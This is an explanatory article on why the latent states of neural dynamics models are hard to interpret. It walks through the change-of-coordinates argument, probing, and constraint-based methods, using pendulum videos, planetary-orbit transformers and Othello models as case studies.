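# Why neural network dynamics models are hard to interpret, and how their latent states can be constrained

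## What a learned dynamics model is, and why prediction does not fix the meaning of its latent state

A neural dynamics model, or world model, is a neural network that learns from recorded observations and actions to predict what an environment will do next. Robots and game-playing programs use these models to compare actions before taking them. The model predicts where each candidate sequence of actions would lead, and a planner picks the best one. *From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) sorts these models by what they predict. Some predict the next observation directly, such as the next video frame. Others compress the observation into a state and predict the next state. An engineer can choose in advance what the state contains, such as positions, velocities and masses, or let training determine it. A state learned in training is called a latent state, and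 it is a list of numbers to which nobody has assigned a meaning.

This causes practical problems. *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models* (Peper, Mao and colleagues, 2025) argues that classical control methods are of little use when the state has no physical variables, and that engineers then cannot get physical guarantees by computing which states the system might reach. Better prediction does not by itself solve the problem. A model that predicts a pendulum perfectly must in a sense contain its angle and speed, but accurate prediction puts almost no limit on how the model represents them.

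### Encoder, transition function and decoder

Two numbers describe the physical state of a pendulum driven by a motor at its pivot: the angle and the speed at which the angle changes. A model that observes the pendulum through a camera receives only images. *Embed to Control* (2015) used this test case with images of 48 by 48 pixels, each showing a line drawn from the centre at the pendulum's angle. The 2,304 pixels in each image therefore carry only one physical quantity, the angle.

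The model has up to three parts:

- The encoder h turns an observation x into a latent state: z = h(x).
- The transition function f moves the latent state forward one step under an action a: z′ = f(z, a).
- The decoder d turns a latent state back into an observation: x′ = d(z′).

To predict further ahead, the model applies f repeatedly, each time to its own last output and the next action. This is called a rollout. Errors build up because each step starts from a prediction that already contains some. For that reason, *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) carries out only the first few actions of a plan and then plans again from a new observation.

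A single frame does not show velocity. A pendulum at an angle of 0.2 radians looks the same whether it is swinging up or down. The usual remedy is to give the encoder several frames. In *Planning from Images with Deep Latent Gaussian Process Dynamics* (2020), for example, each observation of the pendulum is a stack of two consecutive images. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) measured the effect of extra frames on cart-pole, a task in which a sliding cart balances a hinged pole. They trained two kinds of model, then tried to recover the velocities from the latent states. With three frames, the error was 10 to 11% of the error from a control with shuffled velocities. With one frame, it was about 130%. From here on, x stands for enough recent frames to show velocity.

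### Training losses and collapse

Training adjusts the parts together to make some prediction error small. Three errors are common, and many models combine them.

The reconstruction loss, ‖d(f(h(x), a)) − x′‖², compares the decoded prediction with the actual next frame. It forces the latent state to keep whatever the picture shows, including shadows and background texture unrelated to the pendulum's motion. The latent-prediction loss, ‖f(h(x), a) − h(x′)‖², avoids this by leaving out the decoder and comparing the predicted latent state with the encoding of the next frame. The reward loss is used in models that learn a task. A small extra network predicts the reward the agent will receive from the latent state, so the latent state needs to hold only what affects reward.

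Latent prediction has a flaw that the other two do not share in the same form. Both the prediction and its target depend on the encoder, so training can reduce the error by making the encoder's outputs all alike, a failure called collapse. If h gives (0, 0) for every frame, f can achieve zero error by always outputting (0, 0), but the model can no longer tell one pendulum position from another. For this reason, *Delta-JEPA* (2026) describes the loss as degenerate when used alone.

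Collapse can also be partial. *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (2026) describes a case where two different actions lead from one state to two different outcomes. If the encoder gives both outcomes the same latent state, the transition function predicts that state with zero loss. In the pendulum's case, a planner would be unable to distinguish the result of a push to the left from that of a push to the right. The paper adds a second network that must infer the action from the latent states, which it cannot do if the encoder has merged the outcomes. Other designs add a reconstruction or reward loss, or a penalty that keeps latent states spread out.

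These remedies keep information in the latent state but do not determine how that information is arranged. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) notes that even a representation that has not collapsed may hold the true variables only as an invertible mixture.

### The change-of-coordinates argument

Suppose training has produced a perfect model with encoder h, transition function f and decoder d. Let φ be any invertible map on latent states, meaning that some inverse map φ⁻¹ undoes it exactly. Now build a second model:

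1. Its encoder is φ∘h: apply h, then φ. It outputs φ(h(x)).
2. Its transition function is φ∘f∘φ⁻¹. It first undoes φ, which gives back h(x), then applies f with the action, then applies φ again. It outputs φ(f(h(x), a)).
3. Its decoder is d∘φ⁻¹. It undoes φ and applies d. It outputs d(f(h(x), a)), which is exactly the frame that the first model predicts.

In a rollout, the φ at the end of each step cancels the φ⁻¹ at the start of the next, so the two models make the same predictions at every horizon. A reward network can absorb φ⁻¹ in the same way as the decoder. Although the models have different latent states, we cannot use a recording of the pendulum, however long, to choose between them.

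Numbers make this concrete. Leave the motor off, measure the angle from the lowest point, and use a crude step rule for small swings:

angle′ = angle + 0.1·speed
speed′ = speed − 0.1·angle

A pendulum at rest at angle 0.2 has the state (0.2, 0), and the next state is (0.2, −0.02). Suppose φ keeps the angle and replaces the speed with w = speed + 5·angle². This map is invertible, since speed = w − 5·angle². It turns the first state into (0.2, 0.2) and the next into (0.2, 0.18).

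| Step | Angle (sets the frame) | Speed | w |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.02 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.198 | −0.04 | 0.156 |

The frames are identical because the decoder draws the same line in both cases. But w is no longer a speed, since a value of 0.2 means that the pendulum is still when the angle is 0.2 and moving when the angle is 0. Someone who changes the first number from 0.2 to 0, intending to place the resting pendulum at the bottom, gets one that is moving at 0.2 there.

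The transition rule has changed as well. In the new coordinates it reads

angle′ = angle + 0.1·w − 0.5·angle²
w′ = w − 0.1·angle − 5·angle² + 5·(angle′)²

which contains fourth powers of the angle once the last term is written out. It is still a correct rule for the pendulum. Few people would recognise it.

The latent-prediction loss measures error in latent units, so a change of coordinates φ leaves a perfect prediction perfect but can make an imperfect one look better or worse. Dividing every latent state by 100 reduces the squared error by a factor of 10,000, although the latent state contains no more information about the pendulum. If nothing stops this shrinking, it ends in collapse. Designers therefore fix the scale of the latent state, which rules out some changes of coordinates but not rotations, because rotations preserve all distances. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the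 Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, write this out for a world that follows a linear rule, z′ = Az + Ba plus noise, and a latent state that must have a standard bell-curve distribution. For any rotation Q, an encoder that outputs Qz reaches the same minimum loss as one that outputs z, provided that the predictor maps a latent state y and action a to QAQᵀy + QBa. González Laiz, Schmidt and Schneider (2024), in *Self-supervised contrastive learning performs non-linear system identification*, give a similar relation for their own training method, where the latent state can differ from the true one by an invertible matrix L and a shift, and a true rule A is learned as LAL⁻¹.

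Some properties stay the same under every change of coordinates. The pendulum rule above takes about 63 steps to complete one cycle, and so does every rewritten version of it. States of rest also remain states of rest. But a change of coordinates can break the link between a physical quantity and any particular number in the latent state.

Real models have even more freedom in how they represent a state. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider describe their pendulum with three numbers (the sine and cosine of the angle, and the speed), but the latent states of the models they tested on it have 192, 512 and 1,536 numbers. Neural networks also tend to spread each feature over many of these numbers, which Peper and colleagues regard as the core reason latent states are hard to interpret.

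Networks learn some functions more easily than others, so the choice of coordinates matters a great deal in practice. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider passed the true state of cart-pole through zero to three invertible scrambling layers before giving it to LeWorldModel, a model that trains by latent prediction. The input held the same information every time, but the controller solved the task only with zero or one layer, and rollouts got worse with each added layer. Training might therefore favour some coordinates among equivalent models, but the experiment gives no reason to think that angle and speed are the easiest for a network to learn. Any such preference would also depend on the network's design and the optimiser. A model that predicts well may sometimes have a readable state, but the change-of-coordinates argument shows that good predictions cannot guarantee one.

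### Three things "interpretable" can mean

The word covers at least three properties, and the pendulum shows that they come apart.

A known quantity can be read out of the latent state. For example, in the scrambled state (angle, w), the speed is exactly w − 5·angle². This is enough for a monitor that sounds an alarm when the pendulum moves too fast.

Another possible requirement is that each coordinate has a meaning. The scrambled state fails it, and so does the original state rotated by 45 degrees, where the two numbers become p = (angle + speed)/√2 and q = (speed − angle)/√2. Angle and speed are still simple linear combinations of p and q, but neither p nor q is a physical variable. This matters when someone wants to change one quantity at a time. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a household robot that should slide a cup to the left without moving a nearby knife. If one latent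 number mixes the positions of the cup and the knife, a correction meant for the cup can also shift the knife.

A person can understand the transition rule without knowing what the latent state means. The rotated pendulum's rule is p′ = p + 0.1·q and q′ = q − 0.1·p, which is the original rule with new letters. A person who found it inside a trained network would recognise an oscillator but could not tell from the rule that p is not the angle. Conversely, a latent state can consist of exactly the angle and the speed while the transition function is a network with millions of weights that nobody can follow.

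Published definitions do not always distinguish these. Peper and colleagues call a world model physically interpretable if some map v turns latent states into physical states, and if advancing the latent state with the model and then applying v gives the same result as applying v and then following the real physics. The scrambled pendulum meets this definition, with v(angle, w) = (angle, w − 5·angle²). The definition requires a read-out and a correct rule, but it does not require each coordinate to be meaningful on its own.

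Some changes of coordinates are harmless. A model can store an angle in degrees or radians, and it can list the numbers in its state in any order. Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, give the example of two models of a tabletop that store a red and a blue block in opposite slots. With the actions relabelled to match, the models make the same predictions and decisions. Requiring training to recover one exact set of coordinates would treat models as different even when their states mean the same thing.

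### Probes and R²

The standard way to test whether a latent state contains a known quantity is to train a probe, a small model that predicts the quantity from the latent state after the main model has been trained and frozen. For the pendulum, a researcher runs the encoder on many frames with known speeds, fits the probe to predict speed from z, and tests it on recordings not used for fitting. The score is often R², the share of the variation in the quantity that the probe's predictions account for. R² is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that does no better than always predicting the average.

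How well a probe recovers a quantity depends on the type of probe. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the latent numbers, while a nonlinear probe is itself a small neural network. Suppose that angles and speeds are spread evenly and independently between −1 and 1. On the rotated state (p, q), a linear probe for speed reaches an R² of 1. On the scrambled state (angle, w), the best linear probe reaches only about 0.13, because no weighted sum can remove the squared angle, while a nonlinear probe can still reach 1. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider saw the same pattern when they scrambled the state of cart-pole with an invertible nonlinear map: linear probes did poorly and nonlinear ones stayed at 1. A gap between the two scores therefore suggests that the latent state encodes the quantity nonlinearly. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) probed two models of Atari games for object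 positions and game scores. Nonlinear probes did only slightly better than linear ones, which suggests that those models encode these quantities in nearly linear form.

A high R² does not show that the model uses the quantity. If the pendulum's latent state had a third number that stored the speed but had no effect on f or d, a probe could still recover the speed from it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for language models in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. If a probe can predict from a layer's activity whether the model will refuse a request, then refusal is decodable from that layer, but the layer may not compute the refusal. Testing whether it does requires changing the activity and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

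A probe on encoded states also does not test the transition rule. In another cart-pole test, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider left the encoding perfect and added noise to the transitions. The probes' R² stayed at 1 while the controller's reward fell. Latent rollout consistency, a score that compares rolled-out latent states with the ones encoded from what actually happened, fell along with the reward.

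### Reading after training, or constraining during it

Probes leave the model unchanged. The other approach is to add a structural constraint, a requirement beyond accurate prediction that limits the form of the latent state or the transition function. In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) argue for constraints because analysis after the fact leaves training free to organise knowledge in any way, and an explanatory organisation that never formed cannot be extracted later. This seems right for the transition rule and for unknown variables, but it is probably too strong for single known quantities. Zhang's Atari models had no such constraint, yet a linear probe could read object positions from them. Fitting a probe does, however, require choosing what to look for and supplying the true values.

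The remaining freedom of a constraint on the latent state is the set of coordinate changes it still permits. A model is identifiable if a proof shows that training must recover the true variables up to a stated remaining freedom. Without identifiability, the latent state stays "arbitrary up to nonlinear reparameterizations" (Mikulasch and Zenke, 2026, *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching*). In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) proved identifiability up to a rotation for worlds whose variables follow a Gaussian distribution.

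On the toy pendulum, requiring the transition rule to be linear would exclude the version with w but allow the rotated version and every stretched or sheared copy. Labelling a few frames with the true speed would exclude the rotated version too. Each requirement also assumes something about the world or the data. Someone must be able to measure speed to provide the labels, and the rule is linear in angle and speed only for small swings, not for a pendulum that goes over the top.

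## Video of a double pendulum: the right number of variables, but not recognisable ones

A double pendulum has a second arm hinged to the end of the first. Four numbers describe its state: the angle and angular speed of each arm. At high energy its motion is chaotic, so small differences in the starting state soon grow large. In *Automated discovery of fundamental variables hidden in experimental data* (2022), first circulated as *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (2021), Chen, Huang and colleagues tried to recover both the number of variables and the variables themselves from video alone. Their work remains a clean test of what a model learns from prediction when the only added constraint is the size of its latent state, and later teams have reused the videos.

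The videos show nine systems. The team simulated four of them: a disc moving in a circle, a spiral chemical wave, a single pendulum, and an elastic double pendulum whose first arm is a spring. They filmed a real double pendulum, a "swing stick" made of two hinged sticks, and a toy air dancer blown about by a fan. The videos of a lava lamp and a fire came from YouTube. They had 100 videos of the real double pendulum, each trimmed to 11 seconds and reduced to 60 frames a second at 128 by 128 pixels.

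### From video frames to a count

The first network takes two consecutive frames, compresses them into a latent vector of 64 or 8,192 numbers, and decodes that vector into the next two frames. Training minimises the squared pixel error. The model takes no actions as input, and its encoder and decoder together serve as the transition function.

Chen and colleagues checked the predictions by measuring the arms in the predicted frames. For the double pendulum, the angles were off by 0.89 and 1.55 degrees, compared with 2.39 and 3.12 degrees for a baseline that assumes each arm keeps turning at its current speed. The predicted speeds were also more accurate than this baseline's, but they were still off by 67 and 114 degrees per second. For energy, the network only matched a baseline that repeats the input frames, and on the single pendulum it did worse (an error of 0.15 joules against 0.10).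 Repeating the input gives a small error because the energy barely changes from one frame to the next.

The next step was to find out how many of the 64 numbers the model needed. The intrinsic dimension of a system is the smallest number of variables that fully describes its state. If four variables suffice for the double pendulum, its latent vectors should lie on a four-dimensional surface inside the 64-dimensional space, although that surface may be curved and folded.

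The Levina–Bickel estimator measures the dimension of such a surface from the distances between neighbouring points. On a line, doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours inside it. On a flat sheet it gives four times as many, and in four dimensions sixteen times. Neighbours therefore crowd towards the outer edge as the dimension rises. Let T_k be the distance from a latent vector to its k-th nearest neighbour, and T_j the distance to a closer one. If the points are spread evenly over a d-dimensional patch, log(T_k/T_j) averages 1/d, which gives the estimate

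d ≈ 1 / (average of log(T_k/T_j) over the k − 1 closer neighbours).

An average of 0.25 means four dimensions. The estimator repeats this around every latent vector and combines the results.

A smooth change of coordinates can bend and stretch the surface without changing its dimension. The number of variables, like the period of a pendulum, therefore stays the same under such a change, so a correct count is no evidence that any single coordinate means anything.

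The method estimated 2.05 variables for the single pendulum (the true number is 2), 4.71 for the double pendulum (4), 4.89 for the swing stick (4) and 5.34 for the elastic pendulum (6). In a press release from Columbia Engineering (2022), Hod Lipson, whose laboratory did most of the work, called 4.7 "close enough". But ordinary rounding would give 5 for the last three systems. In *Physics-informed Discovery of State Variables in Second-Order and Hamiltonian Systems*, Chavelli, Khoo and colleagues point out that the method gets 4, 4 and 6 by rounding to an even number, and they see a risk of confirmation bias. Even numbers are a sensible guess in mechanics, where every position comes with a speed, but that guess relies on knowledge of physics, which the method was meant not to need.

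The estimated number of variables also depends on the estimator. Four alternatives to Levina–Bickel, applied to the same latent vectors, gave between 3.33 and 5.00 for the double pendulum. Two of them gave more than 5 for the disc moving in a circle, which has two variables. Chen and colleagues found Levina–Bickel accurate by comparing its estimates with known answers, but there is no known answer for a lava lamp.

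### Variables that predict but do not match

A second autoencoder compresses the 64 numbers to the chosen number of variables, four for the double pendulum, and reconstructs the 64 from those four. The team calls these four numbers neural state variables.

The practical advantage of neural state variables is more stable rollouts. In *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos*, Huang, Cho and Chen (2024) ran a program that looks for the moving object in each predicted frame. It never failed on rollouts through neural state variables, whereas rollouts through 64 or 8,192 numbers were less stable. Chen and colleagues' explanation is that a latent vector of 64 numbers has 60 spare directions in which errors can move it away from anything a real pendulum would produce. With only four numbers, they assume, every state reached in a rollout is also the encoding of some real frame. Each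 predicted frame would then stay within one step's error of a real one, which rules out a smeared or broken pendulum but not a sharp picture of a pendulum in the wrong position.

When the team tried to identify the four variables, two of them loosely followed the angles of the arms, according to Columbia Engineering, but the team could not identify the other two. Boyuan Chen, who led the work, said that they had tried angular and linear velocities, kinetic and potential energy, and various combinations, "but nothing seemed to match perfectly". Restarting the training gave the same number of variables but different variables each time. The change-of-coordinates argument suggests that each run merely found different coordinates for the same pendulum, although Columbia Engineering presents the result as a discovery of "alternative physics".

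No single neural state variable was an angle, but together the variables contained at least some of the physical information. For the elastic pendulum, Chen and colleagues fitted a regression from the six neural state variables to the known quantities, and it recovered the two angles approximately, with errors of 7.9 and 14.1 degrees. When they instead used the six directions along which the 64-number latent vectors vary most, the errors roughly doubled, to 14.1 and 28.0 degrees. The angular speeds were harder to recover, with errors of 70 and 163 degrees per second even from the neural state variables.

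Chavelli and colleagues described variables from the same method as entangled or redundant. In their double-pendulum run, two variables followed the horizontal positions of the arms, and the other two were correlated with one of these. In *Learning state variables for physical systems*, a commentary published alongside the 2022 paper, Kramer writes that the variables have no units and that an expert must still interpret them.

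### Smooth trajectories that fill the space

Nothing in the original method controls how the variables change over time. Plots by Huang and colleagues show that the neural state variables often jump across their range between one frame and the next, even while the pendulum swings smoothly. The decoder can undo these jumps, so training does not penalise them, but they make the variables useless for calculus, which needs rates of change.

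The remedy keeps both autoencoders and adds two penalties to the second. Its variables always lie between −1 and 1. The smoothness penalty is

max(0, ‖V(t + 2Δt) − V(t)‖ − 0.1),

where V(t) is the list of variables at time t and Δt is the time between frames. It is zero as long as the variables move by no more than 0.1 over two frames. An optional extra term does the same for single steps longer than 0.05. The distance can also treat opposite sides of the range as joined, so that an angle passing through a full turn does not count as a jump.

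When Huang and colleagues trained with the smoothness penalty alone, the states of the single pendulum collapsed into a tiny region, because shrinking all the variables makes every step short enough to escape the penalty. Stretching that region back to normal size afterwards did not help, and long predictions were worse than those made with the original, unconstrained variables. This is probably because even a jump across the tiny region is shorter than 0.05, so the penalty no longer discourages jumps, and stretching restores them to full size.

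The space-filling penalty keeps the cloud of encoded states from shrinking. It compares the cloud with an even spread over the whole box from −1 to 1, using the Sinkhorn distance, which is roughly the least effort needed to move one cloud of points onto the other. A shrunken cloud is far from an even spread, so its penalty is large. With both penalties, the peak rate of change fell from 42.8 to 7.4 for the single pendulum and from 21.9 to 7.4 for the double pendulum, while the autoencoders' pixel error stayed about the same. The method assumes that the system moves continuously, and Huang and colleagues leave systems with sudden changes, such as collisions, to future work.

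### What smooth variables make possible

Because the variables were smooth, Huang and colleagues could train another network, F, to give the rate of change at every point in the state space, dV/dt = F(V). The system is at rest where F(V) = 0. They solved for these points, decoded them into images, and found pendulums hanging straight down, even though this state need not appear in the training videos.

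The same network can be used to estimate natural frequencies, the rates at which a system oscillates after a small push from rest. Near the rest state V₀, the rule is approximately dV/dt = J(V − V₀), where J is the matrix of derivatives of F at V₀. The frequencies can be calculated from the eigenvalues of J. The estimates below are averages over three training runs, with standard errors.

| System | True frequency (radians per second) | Estimate |
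| --- | --- | --- |
| Mass on a spring | 8.94 | 10.63 ± 1.27 |
| Single pendulum | 5.43 | 5.16 ± 0.29 |
| Double pendulum, fast mode | 14.01 | 16.15 ± 2.30 |
| Double pendulum, slow mode | 6.40 | 6.88 ± 0.87 |

The estimate is 5% too low for the single pendulum and 19% too high for the mass on a spring, the simplest of the four systems. That accuracy is decent for a method that uses only video, but the estimates are not precise measurements. The "true" values for the double pendulum also come from an idealised frictionless model.

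None of this required anyone to know what the variables meant, because the eigenvalues of J stay the same under any smooth change of coordinates whose inverse is also smooth. For the single pendulum in angle and speed, J has the rows (0, 1) and (−29.4, 0). Replacing the speed with speed + 5·angle changes the rows to (−5, 1) and (−54.4, 5). The entries differ, but both matrices have the eigenvalues ±5.42i, so both give a frequency of 5.42. The constraints make it possible to recover properties that do not depend on the choice of coordinates, which is an improvement over the jumping variables, but they do not identify the coordinates themselves.

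To detect chaos, the team divided the range of each of the double pendulum's four variables into ten parts, giving 10,000 boxes, and tracked how quickly a trajectory visited new ones. Chaotic motion keeps reaching new boxes instead of returning to the same ones, as regular motion does. A clustering algorithm split 100 long videos into two groups on this basis. In the group labelled chaotic, trajectories that began close together separated faster and lay further from the rest state, as mechanics predicts. The same procedure on the unconstrained variables missed some of the chaotic videos. Huang and colleagues describe such findings as suggestive until someone verifies them analytically.

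In one demonstration, they added a term −γ(V − V₀) to the learned rule, which pulls every variable towards its resting value, and decoded videos of pendulums that gradually come to rest. The videos look plausible, but the term is not friction, because friction acts on speeds, while this term also pulls the angles directly towards zero. To add real friction, they would have had to know how the variables encode speed.

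### TIDE: closer to familiar quantities

In *Aligning AI-driven Discovery with Human Intuition*, Zhang, Goldfeder and Lipson (2026) try to learn variables that resemble the ones physicists use. Their model, TIDE, trains an encoder, a decoder and a small transition network together, with a penalty on how much the variables change. The penalty covers the differences between consecutive values, the differences between those differences, and so on up to the fourth order, with heavier weights on the higher orders. TIDE rescales each variable to a fixed range before computing the penalty, so shrinking the variables does not reduce it.

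The curves became much smoother. On the double pendulum, TIDE's smoothness score was 1.84, against 52.03 for the 2022 method (lower is smoother). The team then used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula, to express each variable through the known angles and speeds. The squared error of the fitted formulas was 0.007 for TIDE and 0.26 for the earlier variables. A direct measure of shared information between learned and human variables improved much less, from 1.35 to 1.39.

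The formulas themselves are not what a physicist would write. With θ₁ and θ₂ for the angles and ω₁ and ω₂ for the angular speeds, the fourth variable of the double pendulum is

z₄ = 0.00063(ω₂ − ω₁) − 0.0013θ₂ − 0.25 sin(θ₁ − 0.48) + 0.77.

One of the four formulas combines the angles and speeds of both arms. The other three contain almost nothing but the two angles, since speeds appear only in the third, in a term that never exceeds 0.00021. Taken literally, the formulas contain the difference between the two speeds but not each speed separately, which is too little to predict the motion. The missing information is presumably in the part of the variables that the formulas don't fit. The smoothness penalty may explain why speeds have little weight, because a chaotic pendulum's speeds change more abruptly than its angles, and including them would make the variables less smooth. Smoothness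 is a reasonable but imperfect proxy for how recognisable the variables are.

TIDE's counts are closer to the truth than the 2022 method's for two of the six systems with known answers. TIDE gives 4.02 for the double pendulum and 6.00 for the elastic pendulum, while Zhang and colleagues' own run of the 2022 method gave 3.52 and 4.46. The two methods tie at 2.17 on the chemical wave, and the 2022 method is slightly closer on the disc, the single pendulum and the swing stick. Zhang and colleagues credit the smoothness penalty for the improvement. But TIDE also uses a different estimator, DANCo, which uses the angles between neighbours as well as their distances, so the comparison can't show whether the penalty was responsible.

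For systems where the correct number of variables is unknown, the estimated counts differ widely. *Artificial physicist to unravel the laws of nature* (Advanced Science News, 2022) gives the original estimates before rounding. *LyTimeT* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a later model from Columbia that adds a video transformer and a penalty that favours stable motion.

| System | Known count | Chen and colleagues | 2022 method, rerun by Zhang and colleagues | TIDE | LyTimeT |
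| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 4.71 | 3.52 | 4.02 | 4.02 |
| Elastic pendulum | 6 | 5.34 | 4.46 | 6.00 | 6.02 |
| Air dancer | unknown | 7.57 | 4.29 | 3.60 | 8.05 |
| Lava lamp | unknown | 7.89 | 5.05 | 4.99 | 7.99 |
| Fire | unknown | 24.70 | 10.39 | 8.01 | 24.32 |

Yu and colleagues treat the rounded 2022 figures of 8, 8 and 24 as ground truth and count matching them as a success. But those figures are estimates, and a rerun of the same method gave 10.39 for the fire. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (2025) warns that estimators tuned on benchmark data often overfit, so many may not work well on other data. The pendulum counts are credible mainly because people already knew the answers, but nobody knows how many variables the fire needs.

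Chavelli and colleagues do not use a separate estimator. Their model starts with ten variables in pairs, where the second variable in each pair is the rate of change of the first, and a penalty pushes unneeded variables to zero. It kept 2, 4 and 6 variables for the single, double and elastic pendulums. However, they set the weight on accurate reconstruction separately for each system, at 17, 30 and 50, and a higher weight leaves more variables nonzero. It is unclear how to choose this weight for a video of a fire.

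### The freedom that remains

Even if the number of variables is right, the trajectories are smooth and the states fill the box evenly, many changes of coordinates still pass every test. One example rotates the points inside a circle of radius 1 at the centre of the square formed by two of the variables. A point at distance r from the centre turns about it by (1 − r²)² radians, so the angle falls from one radian at the centre to about 32 degrees halfway out and zero at the edge. This swirl is smooth, invertible and area-preserving, so an even spread stays even and the space-filling penalty does not change. It lengthens no small step by more than 62%, so if single steps were shorter than 0.03 before, the smoothness penalty of Huang and colleagues is still zero.

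If the first variable was an angle before the swirl, it is now a nonlinear mixture of both original variables. A decoder that undoes the swirl makes the same predictions. Swirls can also have other strengths and locations, and any number of them can be combined. The two penalties remove the jumping versions and fix the overall scale, but a smooth version of the problem from the toy pendulum remains.

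TIDE's penalty has no threshold, so it does rank smooth versions of the variables against each other, favouring those that change most slowly. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these may not match the quantities people use, because state variables are not unique. They leave open which conditions on the data would make the variables identifiable.

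## A transformer trained on planetary orbits: accurate predictions without Newton's law

Nobody could name all the variables that networks extracted from the pendulum videos. Planetary orbits allow a clearer test, because physicists know both the variables and the law. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described each orbit as an ellipse, which was enough to predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force, F = G·m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits also uses the quantities in Newton's law.

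Their model is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 109 million parameters. They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens (a token is one unit of a transformer's input). Each system has a star and up to ten planets, and the simulation includes the star's pull on the planets but not the planets' pull on each other. Each sequence lists the positions of all the bodies at intervals of either a week or six months. The team divided each coordinate axis, which runs from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun), into 7,000 bins, and the model predicts the bins of the next position. The model isn't given any masses, speeds or forces. It has no separate encoder and transition function, because a transformer computes its latent state afresh at every step from all the positions so far.

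The transformer's predictions are accurate, with an R² above 0.9999. Its squared error is about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that predicts no movement at one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller at a hundred steps ahead.

### How the inductive bias probe works

Every learner has an inductive bias, a preference for some functions over others when a few examples leave many possible. Vafa and colleagues reason that a model that has learned Newtonian mechanics should favour functions of the Newtonian state: the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Their inductive bias probe tests this by retraining the model, whereas an ordinary probe leaves it frozen.

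The procedure is easiest to follow on the smallest example, a walker on a line with five positions. The model reads a sequence of moves (left, right or stay), and the true state is the walker's final position.

1. Give each of the five positions a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Draw 100 examples of move sequences and label each one according to where it ends.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the model on these examples, which means continuing its training on the new task.
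4. Record the copy's answers for sequences outside the 100.
5. Repeat with new random labels until there are 100 fine-tuned copies.

Two sequences that end in the same place should get the same answer from every copy, while two that end in different places should often get different answers. Each property is scored separately, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect. Both scores are needed because a model that gives every sequence the same answer would pass the first test. The transformer scored 0.48 on the first and 0.68 on the second, although the move it rated most likely was always legal. An LSTM, an older design that carries a running memory from step to step, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

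For orbits the state is a list of six continuous numbers, so each of the 100 datasets uses a different random weighted sum of the six as its label. For two inputs x and x′, the probe calculates

I(x, x′) = −average of (m(x) − m(x′))² over the 100 copies,

where m(x) is a copy's answer for x. It then does the same for an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state directly. If the transformer works from the state, pairs that the oracle treats as similar should also be similar for the transformer. They were not. The transformer often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for nearly identical ones.

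### Five formulas for one force

Vafa and colleagues next fine-tuned the model to predict the force vectors on the eight planets of our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points. Its predictions at the other points were poor. They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force, using about 10,000 simulated systems, and ran a symbolic regression on its predictions. They did this for five random samples, which they call galaxies.

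| Sample | Formula found for the force |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19·m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the formulas do not contain the distance. If m₁ is in solar masses, the second is practically a constant, 0.54, because no planet in the data has more than a thousandth of the Sun's mass. For comparison, the team ran symbolic regression on the predictions of an oracle that looks up the two most similar known states, and got Newton's law for all five samples.

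A single fine-tuned transformer made all the predictions, so it has only one rule, however complicated, although Vafa and colleagues write that it behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The formulas more likely disagree because no short formula fits that rule, and the search returned whichever one happened to fit each sample slightly better.

The oracle also has the advantage of being given m₁, which is hard to infer from the positions because a planet's path barely depends on its own mass. If the Earth were twice as heavy, the force on it would double, but it would follow almost the same orbit. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two labelled points from every test system in the training data. They also trained a second transformer on pairs of bodies of similar mass, where both bodies visibly move and the masses noticeably affect the positions.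 The search then returned m₁/exp(r), which is still wrong. This check is more convincing than the five formulas because the model had the necessary information.

Three language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also did poorly in a small version of the test. The prompt included 10 of 450 force values and no hint that the numbers were forces. Newer models have since replaced all three.

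### Othello boards with the same legal moves

If the models do not work from the true state, they may work from something coarser. Vafa and colleagues tested this by training models on lists of moves from Othello, a board game in which two players place discs on 64 squares. The transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time. When they fine-tuned a model to draw the board, it often got squares wrong, but the incorrect board frequently had the same legal moves as the real one.

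The inductive bias probe shows the same pattern. The transformer's score for telling two different boards apart was 0.63 when their legal moves differed and 0.46 when their legal moves were the same. All five network types tested had such a gap. This is a milder form of the partial collapse described earlier for latent prediction. Training only to predict the next move does little to make a model separate boards that allow the same moves.

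A model can score low on the probe and still have learned something useful about the board. The pretrained transformer did no better on the probe's measures than one that started from random weights. But when both learned a new task, judging which colour had more discs, the pretrained one reached 96% accuracy and the other 75%.

### What 7,000 bins do to a map

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) sets out to explain the failure on orbits, starting with the bins. A transformer represents each bin by a list of numbers, called an embedding, which starts out random. Bins 3,500 and 3,501 are neighbours in space, but before training their embeddings are as unrelated as those of bins 3,500 and 12. The model has to learn from data that they are close together.

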